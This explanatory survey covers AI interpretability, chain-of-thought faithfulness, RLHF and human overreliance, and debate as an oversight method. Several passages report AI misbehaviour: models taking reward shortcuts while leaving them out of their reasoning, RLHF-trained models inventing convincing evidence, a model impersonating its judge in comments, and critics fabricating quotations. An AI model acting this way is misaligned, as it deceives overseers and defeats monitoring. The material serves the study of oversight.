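### Explainers that read activations

More recent methods describe a whole activation, the list of numbers at one point inside a model, instead of one neuron at a time.

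*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. An oracle is usually a copy of the model under study with some extra training, and it receives the activations along with the question. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a purpose-built model believes it is in a test or in real use. The researchers ask the question with the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last.

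In a natural language autoencoder, one model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation (*From Correlation to Cause*, 2026). The score measures how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original. This test is more circular than the 2023 method because the verbaliser is trained to write whatever helps the reconstructor. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the method's developers warn that this training objective does not force the text to be faithful.

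Suppose the text is "a question about chemistry, which the model suspects is a test". The reconstructor may need only the words "a question about chemistry" to rebuild the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this case, in which a clause about the activation's role adds nothing to the reconstruction. The clause about suspecting a test could then be false without lowering the score, although a safety researcher would care about that clause most.

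Even a reconstructor that uses the whole text can miss differences in meaning. Suppose one description implies that a number is equally likely to be 3 or 7, and another implies that it is around 5, with a typical error of 2. The best single guess is 5 in both cases, with an average squared error of 4, so the two descriptions get the same score. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead train the verbaliser on how well its text predicts the full range of possible activations. In three families of models, this limited the growth of invented details during training without making the descriptions less useful.

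Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found a way to reduce the number of false claims. They made another change that lets autoencoders use activations from several layers and positions. When they tested autoencoders on practical auditing tasks, performance on every task improved early in training. But prolonged training could worsen performance on some tasks, so developers can't assume that more training gives better explanations.

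Oracles have weaknesses too. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of publicly released oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also found that an oracle's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Asking the same question several times and keeping only answers that mostly agree can help, but it won't remove an error that the oracle makes every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts, where the information is present in the activation but the oracle doesn't put it into words. An oracle may therefore report no sign of deception even when the activation contains one.

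### Changing a part and watching the behaviour

One way to test an explanation is to change the part of the model it describes. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024 and, according to the explanation, a certain neuron holds the year. Researchers can replace that neuron's value with the one it had when the model read "The year after 2000 is". If the explanation is right, the model should now answer 2001. Anyone can read the answer, so the test doesn't rely on an AI's judgment.

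Huang and colleagues ran tests like this on groups of neurons with similar descriptions, such as "numbers" or "locations". On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions rarely changed the output as predicted, about as often as neurons chosen at random. The descriptions did somewhat better for numbers. Choosing neurons by a simple statistic, how closely their activity tracked the relevant words, worked far better on every task. Some neurons therefore did hold the relevant information, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which ones.

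They never found a single neuron that could change the model's answer in this way, and they suspect that neurons are too small a unit because each concept is spread across hundreds of them. An intervention can therefore fail even when the description is right, if the part is too small to matter by itself.

Researchers now more often work with features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, a model answered "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this kind of test bears directly on faithfulness because it can refute the explanation's claim about what the part was doing, which a good reconstruction can't do.

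A probe, the simple kind of program that Gorbett and colleagues used, is a weaker test. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* includes probes as another way to read an activation, which lets researchers examine each claim in an explanation separately. A newly fitted probe wasn't trained alongside the verbaliser, so the two can't have developed a private language. But a probe can show only that the activation contains the information, not that the model uses it.

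A successful intervention shows that a part of the model can change the answer on the prompts tested, but not that this part usually determines the answer. Similarly, pulling the handbrake stops a car, but drivers normally use the brake pedal. The intervention also reveals nothing about other causes that nobody tested.

### Planting a mechanism

Researchers can also build a model with a known secret and see whether the explainer finds it. *Activation Oracles* did this with models given extra training. The oracles had to report information that was in the activations but not in the text, and they had not been trained on activations from such models. Bazzani and Mossing used auditing tasks based on the same principle, in which an explainer has to bring out knowledge that a model hasn't stated, work out whether a hint misled the model, or notice that the model made something up without saying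 so.

A test must rule out other ways for the explainer to reach the right answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that one commonly used task could be done well without access to the model's internals. It also found that the explainer's descriptions often reflected information stored in the explainer instead of information stored in the other model.

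If an explainer reads another model's activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and reports "Paris", the answer may come from the explainer's own training. To rule this out, researchers could train the other model to place the tower in Rome. If the explainer still reported "Paris", it would be drawing on its own training instead of the activation. Researchers could also compare the explainer with a model that sees only the text. They could include test models with nothing planted in them, as Rosu and Wang did to discourage their auditors from inventing findings.

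An explainer that finds a planted secret can find secrets of that kind, but it might still miss a mechanism that arose during ordinary training, which may be subtler or more widely spread through the model. Missing a planted secret is more conclusive, because it means that the explainer's failure to find a secret elsewhere is poor evidence that none exists.

### Predicting new cases

An explanation should also help people predict what the model will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Huang and colleagues tested this for single neurons. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version of this test for whole models, in which people see only the input and the explanation and predict the model's decision. People should also predict the decision without the explanation, because they may be able to guess many decisions from the input alone.

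If an explanation is clear enough to imply a definite prediction and that prediction is wrong, the explanation is mistaken or incomplete. Correct predictions are weaker evidence, because different mechanisms can behave identically on the cases tested. For example, a model that has memorised all the sums up to 100 + 100 gives the same answers to them as one that carries digits, so only larger sums, such as 101 + 250, can distinguish the two. The most useful test cases are those on which rival explanations disagree, so someone has to think of the rival explanations first. Gross and colleagues avoided this problem by proving how accurate their models were over every possible input, but the models were tiny.

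### A model's account of its own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to explain each output. Researchers can test whether this reasoning is faithful by adding something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. They also trained models in settings where a shortcut earned reward.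 The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that a model's reasoning can be much more informative than its final answer. It examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 models with publicly available weights. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint's influence in about 67% of cases, compared with about 12% for someone who read the reasoning.

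These two sets of results lead to very different conclusions when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint. Suppose hints influence 20% of answers, and a model never mentions a hint that it didn't use. If its reasoning mentions 25% of the hints that influenced it, the absence of a mention lowers the chance that a hint influenced the answer only from 20% to about 16%. If its reasoning mentions 88% of them, the chance falls to about 3%. Users therefore need a rate measured for the model and the kind of influence they are worried about, and a rate measured with planted hints may not apply to other influences.

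Reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected solutions in which models took blatantly illogical steps without acknowledging them. When shown its own solutions in a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked out an illogical step in all 13 that people had confirmed as faulty. The researchers take this as a sign that stronger models know when they are being illogical. But Claude also raised 40 false alarms on the set of 69 questions, which weakens this evidence.

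Written reasoning is still useful. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning was much better at catching cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions and outputs. An open admission in the reasoning is strong evidence of cheating, though finding no admission may be only weak evidence that the model was honest.

### When training penalises the reasoning

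Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning, and the model seems to have learned to stop mentioning shortcuts rather than to stop taking them.

During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

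This was one small run that didn't contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

The effect may not always be so large. OpenAI accidentally graded models' written reasoning during training, and presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with the company's analysis. The damage probably depends on how often training penalizes honest admissions and how long it continues.

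Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that this reasoning may now be misleading, which makes it harder to tell whether the models' bad behaviour was intentional. It adds that later models could partly inherit misleading reasoning if developers start their training with reasoning written by the affected models. The harm to the conclusions of Anthropic's own risk report is limited because the report doesn't rely much on written reasoning.

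Google could measure the silent shortcuts only because shortcuts leave signs in the solutions. Someone judging that run by the reasoning alone would have seen talk of shortcuts fall by 61% and concluded that the penalty was working.

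## Why do people accept convincing but wrong AI explanations?

Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them. Similarly, training a model on people's approval can discourage the mistakes people notice and leave the rest.

### What training on approval leaves behind

Developers train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a chatbot's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements. The chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. These scores reflect whether an answer is true only to the extent that the raters could tell.

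Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewers catch 15 of the errors, miss the other five and approve every correct answer. If training corrects the 15 and leaves the five, accuracy rises from 80% to 95%. But the reviewers now catch none of the errors that remain, so their approval no longer helps tell correct answers from wrong ones. A company that still relied on the old catch rate of 75% would wrongly expect them to find most of the remaining errors.

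Training may also replace an obvious error with a convincing one. In the last column of the table, training corrects 10 of the 15 errors and makes the other 5 hard to spot.

| | Before training | Training corrects all 15 | Training corrects 10 and disguises 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers approved | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 5.9% | 5% | 10% |

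In that last case the model has become more accurate, but an approved answer is more likely to be wrong than before.

Reviewers' consistent errors do more damage than their random ones, because a model can learn from a consistent preference for a confident tone but not from an occasional misclick. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives flattery as an example of a simple habit that consistent errors reward. Reviewers do seem to reward flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

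In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a user who told the model they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful". Flattery this crude is much easier to notice than a wrong answer supported by a good argument.

### Measuring the effect on human judges

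*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to measure whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to detect. It compared models on two tasks before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Thirty-five people with experience of such work had three minutes to decide which answer was right, although reading an average passage in full would have taken about 15 minutes. In the programming task, ten students who knew the language had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

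| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training | Share of all judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

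The first column of results covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise must come from wrong answers becoming more convincing, not from easy errors disappearing. Overall, the share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. In one version of the reading task, people judged answers less accurately than they would have by guessing at random.

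The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. The original model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more believable. Its faulty programs were also more tangled, so judges had to rely on testing instead of reading, and the programs often passed every test the judges wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's attempt at the same problem.

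Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had been almost perfect at detecting flaws that researchers had deliberately trained a model to produce. It did little better than chance on these errors. Models rewarded for actually being correct misled people far less often when they were wrong.

### A flaw in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a serious problem with the reading task. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training was given a version cut so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. As a result, it could learn to be persuasive but had little chance of learning to be correct.

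Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the reading task with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying at about 50%. They didn't repeat the part with human judges or rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problems. They say Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, because people judging an AI's work often can't read everything.

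Because of this criticism, the figures in the table are a poor estimate of what RLHF usually does. Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are probably much too large, though they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The two experiments are compatible. A model could score highly by being right when it could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, but when neither was possible, it could only learn to persuade. Reviewers of many AI-built systems are closer to the second situation, and the same selection for persuasiveness could affect AI-made research.

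### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An explanation should help people accept an AI's good answers and reject its bad ones. But when an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their results, even an empty explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI usually had this advantage in the many early studies where people did better with explanations. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%.

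Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument.

People helped by the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence. On the beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an argument for the AI's choice did worse when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews they did better, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy for people to spot.

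Studies of language models have found similar results. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
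| No explanation | 60% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Each row comes from only 25 people who each saw four wrong answers, so a difference of four percentage points is about four judgements and could easily be chance. Even the promising result for two-sided arguments needs a larger test. But in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations also raised acceptance of correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%, without helping people overrule wrong advice. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that wasn't significant.

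Explanations haven't reliably protected experts from AI errors either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations brought it to 63.9%, which wasn't a significant improvement.

### Doctors and an AI that kept getting worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl et al., 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI failing. Forty-eight participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had been told that the AI was 96% accurate, but its advice was right in 90% of the first ten cases, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

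Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. By then the AI was always wrong, and since there were only two possible answers, participants were still following it in about 42% of cases. Anyone who had realised the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the other answer. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes.

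Requiring half the participants to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a common recommendation for preventing overreliance, didn't help. In the last block, these participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first. The accuracy of their unaided answers stayed about the same throughout, so they must have abandoned correct answers after seeing wrong advice. Their confidence in their unaided answers also fell before their trust in the AI did.

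The AI's accuracy fell faster and further than it would in most real failures, and the last block also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, which may have confused people. The AI gave only a verdict, so the experiment is evidence about misplaced trust in general, not about explanations. It is still worrying that so few people noticed when the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong.

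Noticing an error may not be enough to change a person's judgment. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with planted errors, hardly more than the 17% when the AI was right.

### Why a wrong explanation can feel right

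People overestimate how well they understand things even without an AI's help. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices work. After trying, people rated their original understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone who reads and accepts an AI's explanation may never try to write their own, and so may not notice what they don't understand.

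Good writing makes gaps in an explanation easier to miss. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who evaluated AI answers often skimmed them for familiar names and terms. When an answer was fluent and well organised, they tended to fill in its gaps themselves and treat speculation as reasonable elaboration, so they were partly judging their own argument.

People can also lose the skills they need for checking. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice at handling failures as machines do more of the work. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports a 6% decline in detection when doctors who had been using AI performed colonoscopies without it. Fatigue may explain some of this decline, since the number of procedures had also increased.

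Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these weaknesses could feed back into training. Suppose a tired reviewer approves a smooth summary without checking it. If developers treat the approval as a sign of success, the next model learns to write more such summaries, which are even easier to approve. The paper argues for this effect but doesn't measure it. Still, the effect follows from training on approved summaries if reviewers miss more errors over time.

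Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI's output to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. The planted errors would have to resemble those the current model makes, because reviewers might catch every error typical of an older model and still miss all the ones that remain after the current model's training.

### When explanations do help

Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easier to check than to work out. If an AI draws its route through a maze, anyone can see in seconds whether the line crosses a wall. If the AI instead writes that it compared several routes and chose the best, the reader can't use that explanation to check the route.

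*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a version of this for data analysis. When a chatbot linked each claim to the analysis behind it, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than when it gave no explanation. They also tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate than when the chatbot showed only its code. The code contained the evidence too, but presumably took more effort to check.

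A 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and others, cited by Palod and colleagues, also supports the distinction. In that study, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. A two-sided explanation, which is a small-scale version of having AIs argue against each other, may work for a similar reason, by pointing to a specific step that could be wrong.

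Readers have to check the sources an AI supplies. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, some of the wrong answers came with genuine quotations from the passage, chosen to support the wrong conclusion. Confirming that the quotations were in the passage would not have shown readers what the model had left out.

### Understanding and prediction

When someone relies on a chain of AI tools, feeling that they understand the final explanation is weak evidence that it is right. When people in Palod and colleagues' experiment found a model's written reasoning helpful, they accepted its answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. They also rated one-sided arguments that a different model wrote afterwards as helpful more often than the reasoning that preceded the answer.

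A prediction is better evidence of understanding because it can turn out to be wrong. The engineer could have tried to predict from the summary how the training filter would handle reworded questions before testing it. If the summary didn't contain enough information to make that prediction, the engineer had understood less than it seemed.

The engineer should choose the test case and avoid the most obvious one. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the programs were rewarded for passing simple tests, and the judges also wrote simple tests.

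## Can a weak judge reach the truth by making strong AIs argue?

Someone who gets an explanation from one AI can't easily tell what it left out. In debate, a second AI has an incentive to point out what's missing. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs this way. Two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards only the winner. The judge can be much weaker than the debaters because the judge only has to settle the last small point on which they disagree.

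### Finding one false entry in a thousand

Suppose a company's accounts list 1,000 payments that add up to £48,210. An AI called Alice claims the total is £48,300, and another, Bob, disputes this. The judge has the accounts but has time to look up only one payment.

1. Alice has to give a total for each half of the list. It claims £20,000 for payments 1 to 500 and £28,300 for payments 501 to 1,000. The judge checks that these add up to £48,300.
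2. At least one of the two figures must be false, because the true ones add up to £48,210. Bob says that the second is false.
3. Alice splits the second half into payments 501 to 750 and 751 to 1,000, and Bob again picks a false figure.
4. After ten splits, only one payment is in dispute. Alice says that payment 812 was £140. The judge looks it up and finds that it was £50.

Alice could have spread the false £90 over many payments, but Bob would then have had more false figures to choose from. If Alice had given true figures throughout, Bob would have lost no matter which payment it picked. A million payments would take only about twenty splits. Irving and his co-authors use the same method to count prime numbers. A judge who can test whether a single number is prime could settle a dispute about the number of primes below a trillion in about forty splits.

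A debate about the training filter could be even shorter. Bob would only have to point to a reworded test question still in the data, and the engineer could search for it.

### What the judge relies on

The judge doesn't have to believe either AI is honest. In the dispute over the accounts, Alice can be sure of winning only by giving true figures, and Bob wins by finding false ones. Irving and colleagues hope debate works this way in general. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, training AIs to win debates should also train them to answer honestly, whereas a single AI writing a report has no such incentive.

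They also showed that, with perfect play, a judge who can do only fast computations could settle any question in PSPACE, a large class of problems that interactive proofs also cover. Unlike interactive proofs, debate can rely on a human opinion for the final check. But real AIs don't play perfectly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing stronger AIs should therefore focus on learning.

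For honesty to be the winning strategy:

- the debaters must be able to split the question into smaller ones whose answers settle it
- the opponent must be able to find the flaw in a wrong answer
- the judge must get the small questions right
- the debaters must really compete.

Competition is the easiest of these to arrange during training, by making one debater's gain the other's loss. Irving and colleagues warn that if both debaters could earn a reward for seeming honest, they might agree on a consistent lie. The researchers also want the debaters to be equally strong, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob couldn't refute. Using two copies of one model achieves this, but if the model has learned a falsehood, neither copy will dispute it.

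### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported the obfuscated arguments problem, a serious problem seen in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer, and although both debaters knew it contained a mistake, neither could say where.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and, for each range, claims that it contains no factor. To know which claim is false, Bob would have to find a factor. Factoring 8,051 is easy, but no known method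 can factor a number this large in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

Bob would have the same trouble with the accounts if it knew that the total was wrong but not which payment was false. It would have to guess at each of the ten splits, so it would reach the false payment in only about one debate in 1,000.

The judge can't just accept Bob's word that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost every step is right.

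### Two ways to deal with hidden flaws

In 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice writes out the whole argument in steps that a person with enough time could check. Bob can go through every step, and the judge looks only at the one Bob disputes. The researchers proved that the number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The honest debater needs little more computing power than it would take to solve the problem alone, and can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The researchers also checked one of their main theorems in Lean.

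The proof assumes that the AI can write such an argument and predict how people would judge each step. For a large program, Alice would have to explain how and why every part works. Much of what an expert knows from experience is hard to write out this way.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice splits a claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then has to pick one where Bob's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge, so the person doesn't have to check the whole argument.

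Suppose Alice makes ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true claim, so Bob's estimate will be only slightly too low. If Alice hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, Bob's error shrinks to about 1%. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so it gains little by hiding a flaw that neither debater can locate.

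Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without vastly more computing power, even when neither can find the flaw in Alice's argument. An honest Alice can also win, but only if it knows the answers to the smaller claims and the conclusion is stable, meaning that small errors in those claims rarely change the conclusion. If the only available arguments are unstable, the method rejects true claims as well as false ones. The main theorem was originally wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the researchers later found and fixed the error.

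*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the method and gives an example of stability. Suppose the judge will accept a claim if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and Bob has about a one in four chance of catching an error by checking one of them at random. But if Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, one error could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. In the new method, Bob wins immediately by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile.

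If each paper's correctness depends on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more, a full check would cover about 970,000 claims. If Bob has a one in four chance of success at each of the three levels, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in any one debate, so running about 300 debates gives a 99% chance of catching it. This guarantee applies to every question, whereas prover-estimator debate protects against dishonest answers only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do fundamentally better on such problems if it treats human judgement as a black box.

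An argument of 1,000 steps that must all be correct is as fragile as possible, so these methods save little work on it. A proof checker can check such an argument, but only if someone can state every step exactly.

### What experiments with AI judges found

The original experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one on 88.9% of the images. That figure fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name its false digit in advance. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but, unlike debaters in ordinary arguments, they couldn't lie about what a pixel looked like.

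In a 2024 study of language models, Khan and others found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that was hidden from the judge. Kenton and others found weaker and less consistent benefits that year when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. Some of the benefit in the first study may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful evidence from the passage. That benefit wouldn't show that debate helps a judge check a difficult answer.

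In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave judges full access to programming and logic problems. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. In the debates, a copy of that model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

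| Debaters | Judge | Problems the debater and judge could solve alone | Change in the judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

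Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from a single criticism and that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Their results therefore support asking for an independent critique more than they support narrowing a dispute step by step.

### When models train to win

Debate is meant to be a training method, so the most important experiments train models on the judge's decisions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

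Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by impersonating it in comments. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the model also trained as a critic of its own solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high. With training on the right answers, accuracy reached 77.3%. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers without the right answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

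However, honesty wasn't always the best strategy for the critic. It was told to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Against an even weaker judge, it invented quotations, although letting the solver reply reduced the damage. Kenton and colleagues think that models will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They limited criticisms to 150 words, which may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

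The experiment is therefore good evidence that a critic can improve the solver's training, but weaker evidence that the winning argument in any one debate is true. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and others in which accuracy also rose while the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections.

### Are people good enough judges?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people across five experiments to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy didn't change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

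This is an encouraging improvement, especially because about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. But random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so one judge's verdict is still weak evidence. Weighted voting among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debaters can also sway judges with rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a strong first impression. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical tricks may have less effect. But training an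 AI to win debates would also select the tricks that work.

### What happens as the gap grows?

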